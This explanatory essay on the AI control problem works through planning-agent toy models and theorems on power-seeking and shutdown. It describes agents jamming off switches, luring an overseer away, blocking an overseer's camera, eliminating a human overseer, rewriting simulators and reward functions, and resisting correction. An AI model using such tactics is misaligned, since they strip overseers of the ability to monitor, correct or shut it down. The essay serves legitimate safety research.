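# The AI control problem for planning agents: can an objective keep a powerful search from harming people?

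## The question: a planner, its objective and the people who can stop it

The AI control problem is how to build a very capable AI system that does useful work and that people can still correct or switch off. Alan Turing told a Manchester society in 1951 that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control, in a lecture that the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes in *If We Succeed* (2022). In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interrupt "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really desire. Russell repeated this warning in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016). The mathematical version of the problem reduces the machine to a planner but keeps both of Wiener's concerns, that the machine may have the wrong purpose and that nobody may be able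 to stop it.

### A planner in numbers

A planner, or planning agent, is a program that lists possible plans, predicts and scores the result of each, and carries out the plan with the highest score. Shah and Krakovna write this procedure in four lines in *AGI safety course workbook*, teaching material from Google DeepMind. The scores come from the planner's objective, a rule that gives each outcome a number. Economists call such a rule a utility function. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, researchers call the numbers rewards.

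An office robot has the job of fetching coffee. The usual model of its situation is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and the rewards. The state includes where the robot is, whether it is running, whether its off switch works, whether the coffee has arrived, and the health of a potted plant on the direct route. The robot can drive straight, which takes two steps and flattens the plant, or go around it, which takes three. A colleague sits next to the robot's dock and, with probability 0.2, switches the robot off as it drives past her. The reward is 1 when the coffee arrives and 0 otherwise.

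A policy is a rule that determines which action the robot takes in each situation, and a trajectory is one complete run, from the first action to the end or to shutdown. The policy "drive straight" has two possible trajectories. In one, the coffee arrives after two steps; in the other, the colleague stops the robot and the coffee never arrives. Comparing early coffee with late coffee requires a discount factor, γ, which is the value of a reward one step later as a fraction of its value now. If γ = 0.9, coffee after two steps is worth 0.9² = 0.81, and coffee after three steps is worth 0.9³ = 0.729.

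The expected utility of a policy π is the average of these discounted totals over its trajectories, weighted by their probabilities:

U(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Driving straight scores 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.648 and going round scores 0.8 × 0.729 = 0.583, so the planner drives straight, over the plant. The planner is working as designed. The state includes the plant but the reward does not, so flattening the plant doesn't lower the score, while going round it would lower the score by about 0.065.

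The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, uses a theorem from economics to argue that a capable machine would maximise expected utility. The theorem shows that an agent whose choices fit no utility function can lose resources for nothing in return. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, for example, can burn petrol driving in circles without becoming better off. Omohundro expects a machine that improves itself to remove such faults. His argument supports consistency but doesn't establish which utility function the machine will have.

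### Why a better search makes a bad objective worse

The flattened plant is a side effect, a change to the world that the task did not require and the objective does not mention. A weaker planner might have spared the plant by luck, if its search had found only plans that went around it. As the list of plans grows, the best score can only stay the same or rise, but the designer may like the winning plan less.

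Russell explained in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, optimisation will often push the others to extreme values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a version of this. People care about L attributes of the world, the objective counts only J of them, and the attributes compete for resources. If the objective is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it counts, and the optimisation converges, then every uncounted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because any resource still going to it could have raised the score if moved to a counted one. The result depends on this competition for resources. If the direct route did not run past the plant, the same objective would not harm it.

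*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of AI systems finding solutions that their makers had not foreseen. In one, researchers trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners and used the game's score as the reward, because they assumed that a high score meant finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there indefinitely, catching fire and ramming other boats, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The same reward would probably have produced ordinary racing with a different layout of targets, as Dharna and colleagues remark, so one cannot check an objective just by reading it.

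Having a person do the scoring doesn't solve the problem either. In another of their cases, people watched video clips of a robot hand and judged which clip came closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth.

Fixes of that kind usually work once somebody has seen the problem. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that this is not enough with a very capable agent, because it could fail in too many ways to list beforehand. Their example is an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages few and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent can therefore reduce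 the number of outages by loosening the thresholds, and keep passing the tests by rewriting the simulator. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent acting at random would be unlikely to get a code change accepted.

They also put a number on the difficulty. Write r* for what the designer really values and r̂ for the objective that the agent receives. Under their assumptions, an agent that knows its environment and maximises r̂ stays above a chosen safety threshold only if

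I(r*; r̂) ≥ D / p

The left side is the information, in bits, that r̂ carries about r*. D measures how far the threshold lies above what an agent with an arbitrary goal would achieve. For each outcome, a capable agent trying to bring it about has some average chance of success over the environments it might face, and p is the largest of these averages. If p is one in a million, the designer has to convey about a million times D bits, because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be within reach and has to mark enough safe ones to cover the possibilities.

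The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. In a second version, the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, and Marklund and colleagues think the bound would still be prohibitive. Human values have far more pattern than that, and a learner that picked up the pattern could need many fewer bits, though we can't tell from the theorem how many fewer.

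Experiments have given mixed results on whether more capable systems exploit their objectives more. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments with flawed rewards and varied the agents' model size, training time, how finely they could act and how well they could observe. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true reward, which sometimes fell sharply once ability passed a threshold. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents on long tasks, found the opposite trend. Stronger models had a smaller gap between their results on tests they could see and tests they could not, though the gap was never zero.

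The two results can be reconciled. In *SpecBench*, nearly every model came close to full marks on the visible tests, so a shoddy program could score little higher than a sound one, and the stronger models were better at writing sound programs. The argument about planners concerns objectives under which a bad plan, such as flattening the plant, scores strictly higher than a good one.

### The coffee robot and its off switch

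The other harm is interference with the people in charge, such as the colleague with the switch. The standard illustration comes from Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019): "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." He argues that a machine clever enough to foresee being switched off will treat disabling the switch as part of fetching the coffee, and that the same is true if its goal is to cure cancer or calculate digits of pi. He says this holds for "more or less" any definite objective, and *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) stresses that qualification.

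The office robot makes the qualification exact. Suppose that it can jam its own off switch before leaving the dock, at a cost of one step. That gives four policies:

| Policy | Steps to coffee | Chance that it arrives | Expected utility | Chance of a flattened plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jam the switch, drive straight | 3 | 1 | 0.729 | 1 |
| Jam the switch, go round | 4 | 1 | 0.656 | 0 |
| Drive straight | 2 | 0.8 | 0.648 | 0.8 |
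| Go round | 3 | 0.8 | 0.583 | 0 |

A sensible designer would want the agent to go round and leave the switch working, but that policy ranks last. The reward has no term for survival or for the switch, so jamming the switch ranks first only because it raises the chance of coffee. An agent has an instrumental incentive to bring something about when doing so serves an objective that does not include it.

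Omohundro gave the general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). His example was a chess robot that can play no more chess once it is switched off, so its utility function ranks shutdown among the worst outcomes. He similarly derived "drives" to gather resources and to protect the utility function from change. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom avoided the psychological term "drive", since people do things like filing tax returns without having a drive to do them. His "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that some intermediate goals help with so wide a range of final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. One such intermediate goal is keeping one's present final goals. A coffee-fetching robot that is reprogrammed to water plants will fetch no coffee, so it has an incentive to avoid correction in general, as well as shutdown. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*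 (2014) called the control problem "the essential task of our age". Russell's *Human Compatible* attributed the problem to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people fix an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it.

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, questions the step in Bostrom's thesis from "this would help with many goals" to "many agents will probably pursue it". The office robot example shows that this step can fail. If the colleague presses the switch with probability q, driving straight scores (1 − q)γ² and jamming first scores γ³, so jamming scores higher only when q is greater than 1 − γ, or above 10 percent when γ = 0.9. At 5 percent, jamming would still make getting the coffee more certain, but driving straight scores higher, 0.770 to 0.729. The informal argument shows that avoiding shutdown is useful, but whether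 a planner does it depends on what the planner gives up by doing it and how heavily the objective discounts delay. As γ approaches 1, almost any risk of shutdown is enough to make jamming the better choice.

An obvious fix is to penalize the robot for touching the switch. Subtracting 0.1 for jamming lowers the best jamming policy's score to 0.629, below the 0.648 for driving straight. But if the robot can also send the colleague a message calling her away to a meeting, that takes one step, leaves the switch working and scores 0.729. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) object that a penalty directs the search towards forms of manipulation that the penalty's wording does not cover. They add that running a search that would harm people if it succeeded is already a mistake, even if everyone expects it to fail.

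### The formal question and its limit

Is there an objective, or a rule for choosing among plans, under which a very capable planner is useful, leaves the rest of the world alone and accepts correction? The question includes usefulness because a machine that does nothing would meet the other conditions. It includes rules for choosing because, although most proposals change the objective, one can also keep the objective and stop the planner from always taking the plan that scores highest.

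Even a good answer to this question would be about planners, whereas the leading AI systems of 2026 are trained. Training a model on an objective does not guarantee that the model adopts it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes two gaps: the training objective is at best a stand-in for what people want, and the trained system does not fully satisfy even that objective. Shah and Krakovna teach a related distinction between specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation. In specification gaming, the training signal itself is wrong, as with the boat. In goal misgeneralisation, the signal is right wherever the developers applied it, but the system still competently pursues something else. Writing the goal into a prompt does not close the gap either. Conitzer points out that earlier training and higher-level instructions also shape what a language model does, so a model trained to complete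 every task might delay a shutdown even if its prompt makes shutting down the top priority.

The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that language models trained on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game went on to rewrite their own reward functions, though they had not been trained to do so. This happened in under one percent of cases, after training that the review calls artificial, but retraining the models on tasks without the gaming did not eliminate the behaviour.

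## A robot that blocks the camera: Armstrong's box-pushing model

In 2015 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, suggested a toy model of the control problem that people could analyse without loaded words such as "consciousness" and "autonomy". Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, responded with a robot that can push six boxes around a grid five squares high and seven wide. The bottom right corner is a hole that can hold all six. A camera in the bottom left corner looks along the bottom row towards the hole, and a simple program switches the robot off as soon as the camera detects a box there.

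The designers want one box in the hole. They give the robot a reward of 1, and never more than 1, for having a box in the hole after the switch-off, and they subtract a tiny penalty ε for every step. The flaw is that, because of noise, each box in the hole registers with a probability of only 0.99. One box therefore has an expected reward of 0.99, two have 1 − 0.01² = 0.9999, and six have 1 − 0.01⁶ = 0.999999999999.

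If the robot pushes in the nearest box, the program stops it at 0.99. The winning plan in Armstrong's model starts by pushing a box into the bottom row, between the camera and the hole. The robot then pushes the other five into the hole from above, where the camera can't detect them. Finally, it goes behind the blocking box and pushes that in too. The camera now has a clear view, and the program switches the robot off.

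The robot never touches the switch or the camera, so a penalty for tampering with either would not apply. It delays shutdown until the switch can no longer serve the designers' purpose, but it doesn't avoid shutdown altogether, because it gets the reward only after being shut down.

### When the extra boxes pay

Each further box adds a hundredth of what the one before it added. At a step cost of 0.0001, the sums are:

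| Boxes in the hole | Expected reward before step costs | Added by the last box | Extra moves that the last box is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9,900 |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 0.0099 | 99 |
| 3 | 0.999999 | 0.000099 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.999999999999 | 0.000000000099 | under a millionth |

Cheating gains the robot about 0.01 in total, nearly all of it from the second box. That is enough to offset up to about 100 extra moves. At this step cost, a planner would block the camera and stop at two boxes, because a third box takes at least one more move and adds slightly less than the step cost of that move. For Armstrong's full six-box plan to score highest, the step cost ε has to be below about one ten-billionth.

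The writer Gwern Branwen programmed the model and gives a starting board in *DQN agent in toy control problem*, which makes it possible to count the moves. The robot starts in the top right corner with a box directly below it, so three moves down put that box in the hole. The shortest plan that gets two boxes in takes eleven:

1. Down twice, which leaves the first box just above the hole.
2. Left and down, which pushes a second box into the bottom row and blocks the camera.
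3. Up, right and down, which drops the first box into the hole unobserved.
4. Left twice, down and right, which pushes the blocking box in.

With a step penalty of 0.0001, the honest plan scores 0.9897 and the cheating plan 0.9988. The cheating plan's eight extra moves raise the score as long as the penalty is below about 0.0012 a step. At 0.002, the honest plan wins, 0.984 to 0.978, and the robot looks well designed. But the objective still rewards two boxes more than one, so the fault returns as soon as something else changes. Branwen, for instance, lowered the 0.99 to 0.8 to speed up learning. The second box then adds 0.16, enough to offset the penalty for 80 extra moves even at 0.002 a step.

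### What the robot's model has to contain

A planner can find the plan only if its model of the world includes all of the following:

1. how the robot and the boxes move;
2. that a box in the hole may fail to register, so that a second one helps;
3. that something will switch the robot off, after which it can add no more boxes;
4. that the trigger is the camera detecting a box in the hole;
5. that a box in the bottom row blocks the camera's view.

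Without the first item, the robot can do nothing useful. If any one of the other items is missing, the robot normally pushes in one box and the program switches it off, as the designers intended. Adding the missing item makes the model more accurate but the robot's behaviour worse.

Branwen makes this argument in *AI Risk Demos* about a variant by Tallinn, in which a human overseer stands on the grid. Sats's 2017 bachelor's thesis at the University of Tartu, *Visualization of the AI Control Problem*, sets out the rules. The robot loses 1 point per move and gains 100 for each box it delivers, while the human gains only from the first box. The human can stop the robot at any time, but the robot can eliminate the human by driving into the human's square. If the planner's model treats the human as just another obstacle and has the run end after one delivery, the best plan is to deliver one box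 quickly. If the model includes the fact that the human ends the run, the best plan is to eliminate the human first and then deliver every box.

Branwen also considers giving the robot an extra action that makes it immune to being stopped. Taking that action uses up a move, so it is worthwhile only if the robot's movements are random enough that it might reach the human too late. The coffee robot faced the same trade-off in deciding whether to jam its switch.

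Giving the robot less autonomy doesn't help much. Armstrong describes a version in which an adviser program has the faulty objective and the robot only pushes the boxes the adviser names. The result is the same, because the adviser names a box, waits until the robot has pushed it in front of the camera, and then names another.

### Trial and error, and search

A robot that can practise doesn't need a model of the camera. A trial-and-error learner makes random moves, and the moves that preceded a reward become more likely. The robot would have to block the camera and get a second box in by accident many times before it learned the strategy. Branwen used a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each move from experience, and reports in *AI Risk Demos* that it learned the bad strategy after perhaps 100,000 trials.

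This is weak evidence. Branwen writes on the technical page that by 30,000 actions the network seemed to push a box into the bottom row first, but that "it's hard to tell what the DQN is thinking". The published code also contains what looks like a bug. It passes the network the length of a list instead of the board, so the network may have been choosing moves without any information about where the boxes were.

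A commenter objected at the time that, with learning this slow, somebody would notice the robot going wrong long before it had perfected the plan. Branwen answers that a planner does not need to practise. A tree search starts from the current board, simulates the possible moves, then the moves that could follow each of those, and passes the value of the best endings back to the first move. It can find the camera-blocking plan even if the robot has never blocked a camera, so a record of good conduct is no evidence that the next run will be good.

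Branwen suggests that a search of 1,000 steps might usually find good plans and one of 10,000 might usually find bad ones. Those figures are only illustrative, but the starting board gives some reason to expect the pattern. With four possible moves a turn, there are 64 sequences of three moves, including the honest plan. Getting two boxes in takes at least eleven moves, and there are about 4.2 million sequences of that length. An exhaustive search that looks between three and ten moves ahead therefore finds only the honest plan.

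The objection still partly holds in a different form. A planner that works by simulation has its plan ready before it acts, and on a grid this small a person could read the plan and reject it. But that safeguard depends on people understanding the plan's purpose, which is much less certain when the search plans better than they do.

### The same robot with more foresight

Armstrong later programmed a simplified version in Python and made an animated video of it. The simplified grid has so few possible positions that the program can calculate the value of every action in every position. It does so in rounds, each of which extends the robot's foresight by one step:

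| Rounds of calculation | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Moves at random |
| 3 | Crashes itself quickly, to stop paying for steps |
| 6 | Pushes in one box, and the camera program switches it off |
| 17 | Blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes |
| 20 | Blocks the camera and pushes in every box by the most efficient route |
| 45 | Has a fully updated table, and so takes the most efficient plan from any starting position |

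Between rounds 6 and 16 the robot does exactly what its designers wanted, and nothing in its behaviour indicates what will happen at round 17. Its objective is the same throughout. Pan and colleagues found similarly abrupt changes in some of their trained agents.

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned Armstrong's model into a test environment called Camera Dropbox. It has a four-by-four grid and, in the basic version, two boxes. The reward is 1 for every box in the hole, minus 0.01 per step, and a run lasts at most 50 steps. The step penalties total at most 0.5, so getting the second box in is always worth the extra steps. As the researchers lengthened the planning horizon, the agent went from failing at the task, to pushing in one box, to blocking the camera and pushing in both.

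They also varied how many boxes it took to block the camera. The more boxes it took, the further ahead the agent could plan without cheating. They point out that in practice, designers won't know how complicated such a trick is and will have to guess conservatively.

Camera Dropbox is also better evidence than Branwen's experiment that trial and error is enough. Farquhar and colleagues trained neural networks on it by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the networks learned to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports a final rate of 91.5 percent for cheating and 7.7 percent for the intended behaviour. Heath took these figures from data the DeepMind team had released, so they are not an independent replication.

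### Proposed repairs

The most common objection to Armstrong's model was that the designers could have written the correct reward. His first version gave a reward of 1 for every box, and readers asked why anyone would program that. In reply, he added the noisy sensor to make the mistake a small one. One reader still objected that a penalty for surplus boxes would outweigh the error, which was then 0.1 percent. Armstrong replied that he meant the model to be excessively simple. But the objection is right, and it also holds at one percent. A penalty of 0.01 for the second box is larger than the 0.0099 reward that box adds, so the cheating plan loses even if steps carry no penalty.

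The penalty works only if something other than the camera counts the boxes, because penalising boxes that the camera detects gives the robot another reason to block it. The designers also have to know that surplus boxes are the problem. That is obvious on this grid, but one reader suggested a follow-up with more complex mechanics, where the bad strategy would be harder to spot. Later designs that penalise side effects in general are meant to work without designers having to list each fault.

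Farquhar and colleagues list four assumptions behind correcting a reward after the fact. The overseers must be able to tell that a run went badly, devise a fix that doesn't break the agent, switch the agent off and replace it, and do all this before serious damage occurs. Armstrong's robot undermines the first assumption because it blocks the camera the designers rely on to tell whether a run went badly.

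A second proposal was to end the run whenever anything blocks the camera's view, as well as when a box reaches the hole. This prevents the camera-blocking plan, but it also cuts short honest runs in which the robot pushes its one box along the bottom row, because that box blocks the view on its way. Such a loss of useful performance from a safety measure is called a safety tax, and here it is small. On Branwen's starting board it is zero, because the honest plan goes straight down the right-hand side. But the objective still favours a second box, and the repair blocks only one way of getting it. In Tallinn's variant, which has no camera, the same preference for more boxes leads the robot to the human instead.

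The overseer could also run the robot's program in advance and step in if it predicts a bad outcome. This works while the overseer is the better predictor. Armstrong argues that it fails once the robot can run the overseer's program too, because two programs that each simulate the other and react to the result will not settle on an answer except in special cases. He gives no proof, but the proposal depends on the overseer remaining the better predictor, an assumption that the control problem calls into question.

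The remaining repair shortens the planning and leaves the reward unchanged. *MONA* is named after its method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, in which training ignores rewards that come after the current step. The overseer supplies the foresight by scoring how promising each action looks. Training then gives the robot no credit for the second box that blocking the camera would later make possible, and an overseer who sees no point in blocking it won't approve the move. With approval scores calculated from a policy that behaves as intended, the cheating rate in Camera Dropbox fell to zero and the robot did the task properly 99.9 percent of the time.

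Those scores came from a policy that already solved the task, which real overseers won't have. Heath replaced them with scores from a model trained to recognise good and bad runs. In the best of these trials the cheating rate was again zero, but the robot completed the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Training lasted only 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original, so the result is weak evidence of what a learned overseer could achieve. Even with a good overseer, the agent will not learn excellent plans whose value the overseer doesn't understand.

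Marklund and colleagues prove that a middle setting of this general kind can exist. Their planner stays close to a harmless default policy, and a single number sets how far the objective can pull it away. Their result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is that under a mild condition, some objective and some strength of pull do better on average than the default alone, however little information the designer can convey. The theorem does not give the right strength. Quantilizers, a later design that limits the search directly, have the same difficulty.

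## Theorems on whether most objectives favour avoiding shutdown

The coffee robot and the box-pushing robot had a reason to avoid shutdown, but people chose their objectives to illustrate the problem. A robot whose reward is highest when it is off will switch itself off. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) kept the environment fixed and varied the reward to find out how common each kind of objective is. They proved that in MDPs with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which often means avoiding shutdown.

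### Counting objectives on a small graph

Suppose a robot at its dock can either switch itself off or enter a corridor that leads to a kitchen, a library and a workshop. It can't wait at the dock or in the corridor, and once it enters a room it stays there for good. The graph therefore has one shutdown state and three other end states.

The robot collects a state's reward for every step it spends there. If it maximises its average reward over an endless run, the rewards of the dock and the corridor make no difference, because it passes through each only once. It therefore goes to the end state with the highest reward. There are 4! = 24 ways to distribute the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 over the four end states. The shutdown state has the highest reward in six of them, so a quarter of the orderings favour shutdown and three quarters favour the corridor.

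The proof pairs each ordering that favours shutdown with others that don't. If an ordering favours shutdown, exchanging the rewards of the shutdown state and the kitchen makes the robot go to the kitchen instead. The same works for the library and the workshop, so each ordering that favours shutdown has three partners that don't, and no two orderings that favour shutdown share a partner. With n other end states, the share of orderings that favour shutdown is 1/(n + 1), which is half for one room and one percent for 99.

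Turner and colleagues apply the general theorem to Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other long-run patterns. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's actual score.

Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state as the reward per step that an optimal agent could expect to earn after leaving it, averaged over possible reward functions. If each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2. The corridor has a power of 3/4, the expected value of the best of three such numbers. Power in this sense reflects the agent's options, and an agent can gain it without making anyone else worse off. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand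 when seeking power disempowers others.

### What the theorem assumes

Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking any reward function and considering every way of redistributing its rewards among the states. They say that most reward functions favour the larger set of options if, in every case, at least as many of these versions favour it as favour the smaller set. Each version counts equally, although they note that some may be more likely in practice because AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

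The symmetry condition requires the larger set of futures to contain a copy of the smaller one, with only the names of the states changed. In the graph, staying in the kitchen forever is a copy of staying off forever. Suppose instead that the corridor has a single door, which sends the robot to one of the three rooms at random. The robot can no longer choose a particular room, so no option beyond the door is a copy of staying off, and whether most arrangements favour shutdown depends on the values being arranged. If one end state is worth 1 and the other three are worth 0, a quarter of the arrangements favour shutdown. If three are worth 1 and one is worth 0, three quarters of them favour it.

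The theorem also assumes a finite environment and an agent that acts optimally and cares only about its long-run average reward. Such an agent has no penalty for delay, which is what kept the coffee robot from jamming its switch when the risk of shutdown was low. At the other extreme, a robot with a discount factor of 0 considers only its next state. It compares being off with being in the corridor, and each ranks higher in half of all orderings. A second theorem by Turner and colleagues holds for every discount factor but requires a stricter match between the two sets of futures. The graph doesn't meet this requirement because the corridor delays the robot's arrival in the rooms by a step.

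Finally, the count depends on treating shutdown as one state. Under most orderings, the robot also avoids ending in the kitchen, or in any other single end state. Shutdown differs from the rooms only in environments where the robot can leave a room after entering it. There the robot may pass through the kitchen on its way to somewhere better, but it can never leave shutdown, so under most orderings it avoids shutdown entirely.

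Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, turns this into an objection. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can move about counting sheep but can never leave. With nine Dreamland states and the same three rooms, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in nine of twelve cases, so three quarters of the orderings now favour going there. If the count predicts behaviour, designers can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead value all the sheep-counting states about equally, then counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour. The objection does not refute the theorem, but it undermines reading the three quarters as a probability.

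### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real agents are rarely optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli replaced the assumption of optimality with a weaker one, that changing some parameter of the agent can redirect its choice. One of their examples is a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. It doesn't optimise anything, but it picks B at five settings out of six. A procedure that always picks A is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

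Training also narrows what an agent might be pursuing, so a count over all reward functions may include many that no trained agent would have. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) counts only the reward functions that fit the agent's training, meaning those under which everything the agent does in its training states is optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end both fit that training. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

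Their theorem places the trained agent in a new state, where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can reach none of its training states. Shutdown pays its reward once. The agent can also reach at least one recurrent state, a state to which it can keep returning, and which pays every time. Write r(off) and r(rec) for the two rewards and V for the number of visits to the recurrent state, discounted for delay. The proof has four steps:

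1. Suppose that shutting down is optimal under some reward function that fits the training. Then r(off) is at least V × r(rec), because otherwise the agent would do better by revisiting the recurrent state.
2. If the discount factor is high enough, V is greater than 1, so r(off) is greater than r(rec).
3. Swap the two rewards. Shutting down now pays only r(rec), while the recurrent state pays V × r(off), which is more, so the agent carries on.
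4. Both states lie outside the training, so the swapped reward function fits the training just as well as the original did.

With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 per step in a room where the robot can stay from the next step on has a total value of V = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If shutdown gives a single reward of 10 and the room gives 0.5 per step, shutting down is worth 10 and staying in the room is worth 5. Swapping the two rewards makes shutting down worth 0.5 and staying worth 100. With n such recurrent states, swapping shutdown's reward with each state's in turn gives every reward function that favours shutdown n partners that favour carrying on, so at least n/(n + 1) of the functions avoid shutdown.

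The proof requires rewards that are never negative. If every step has a negative reward and being off has a reward of zero, an optimal agent shuts down at once, much as Armstrong's robot crashed itself when it planned only three steps ahead.

### Are all the compatible goals equally likely?

Krakovna and Kramar turn a share of reward functions into a prediction by assuming that the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. They call this a simplification and would like later work to relax it. Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A person who comes across an unattended albino snake has probably never had to decide whether to take one, but has learned not to steal, and so will probably leave it. The person could also kill the snake or scare children with it, but these extra options hardly affect the prediction,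 even though each adds reward functions that favour doing something wrong. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems also learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. An agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests in familiar situations would therefore probably honour one in a new situation.

The small graph shows how much depends on this assumption. Each ordering that favours shutdown has three partners that don't. If training makes the ordering that favours shutdown 27 times as likely as each partner, the robot shuts down with a probability of 27/30, or 90 percent. If training makes it a third as likely, the probability is 10 percent. The probability is 25 percent only if training has no effect on the odds, and the proof gives no reason to think so.

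But rejecting equal likelihood doesn't show that agents will accept shutdown. Generalising from similar cases can also lead an agent to resist it. An agent that earned its rewards by finishing tasks despite various obstacles might treat a shutdown request as one more obstacle. Thorstad accepts that the lack of experience with shutdown requests in current training may be a real concern. How a given system generalises is an empirical question, and experiments on language models have found both compliance and resistance.

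Thorstad makes a related criticism of the original theorem. An agent that values being shut down at 3 and no other state above 2 will choose to shut down. Most permutations of those values would make it do something else, but the agent acts on the values it has. We can't conclude that it was lucky to have them without knowing how easily its training could have produced the others, and Thorstad points out that Turner's model doesn't include training.

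### Random desires and incomparable options

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what follows from rational choice alone. He finds that the agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, that preserve its present desires and that give it more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence as such, and thinks the agent is no more likely than not to make choices that promote its own survival.

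The small graph shows how this result fits with that of Turner and colleagues, despite the apparent contradiction. If the only alternative to shutdown is a single room, exactly half of the orderings favour each, as Gallow would expect. The share favouring survival rises to three quarters only when the robot can choose among three rooms. The increase comes from having more choices later, which is Gallow's third bias. He agrees that this bias can coincide with survival in particular decisions. His biases are also modest. He counts one of n options as favoured if its chance of being chosen is better than 1/n, so with ten options a favoured one could have only an 11 percent chance.

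In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replaces the MDP with a more general model, in which an agent makes a finite series of choices leading to a final outcome. He measures power by the set of lotteries the agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. The agent's goals are random. Every outcome is equally likely to be the one it values most, and any pattern of values is possible except indifference to everything.

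His positive results confirm part of the informal argument. If one option offers every lottery that another does and some more, a random agent is more likely to take it. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to take it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this description, because a destroyed agent is left with one lottery, and a surviving agent could usually get much the same lottery by doing nothing. But the result assumes that the agent loses none of its existing options by gaining the extra ones. The coffee robot loses a step when it jams its switch, so it can no longer deliver the coffee in two steps, and neither set of lotteries contains the other.

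Tarsney's negative result is that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what random agents will prefer. Suppose that there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Option B lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The agent's expected utility then depends on how easily it is satisfied:

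| The agent's goals | A: rule out one outcome | B: triple the odds of one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please chooses A to protect against the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please chooses B for a better chance of the one good outcome. We can't say which option a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

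The ranking is much clearer near the top of the scale. An agent able to bring about any outcome with certainty can achieve its goals at least as well as it could from any other position. Most agents would therefore find such a position tempting, unless reaching it would greatly set back their goals or they can already expect something very good without it. Tarsney thinks the results may be relatively uninformative in a world where many actors hold each other in check. They are therefore more informative about a system that could gain near-total control by evading shutdown than about an office robot. He argues only that power is useful for many goals, not that the goals of real AI systems are random.

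### When accepting shutdown survives a change of setting

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, ask whether an agent that shuts down in testing will still do so in a slightly different environment. Krakovna and Kramar studied nearly the opposite case, in which the agent could reach only unfamiliar states.

Their first theorem concerns near-optimal agents with a known reward function. Suppose every policy within some margin of optimal reaches shutdown within N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, policies within half that margin of optimal reach it within N + 1 steps. Two environments are similar if their rewards and transitions nearly match, both at the next step and further ahead.

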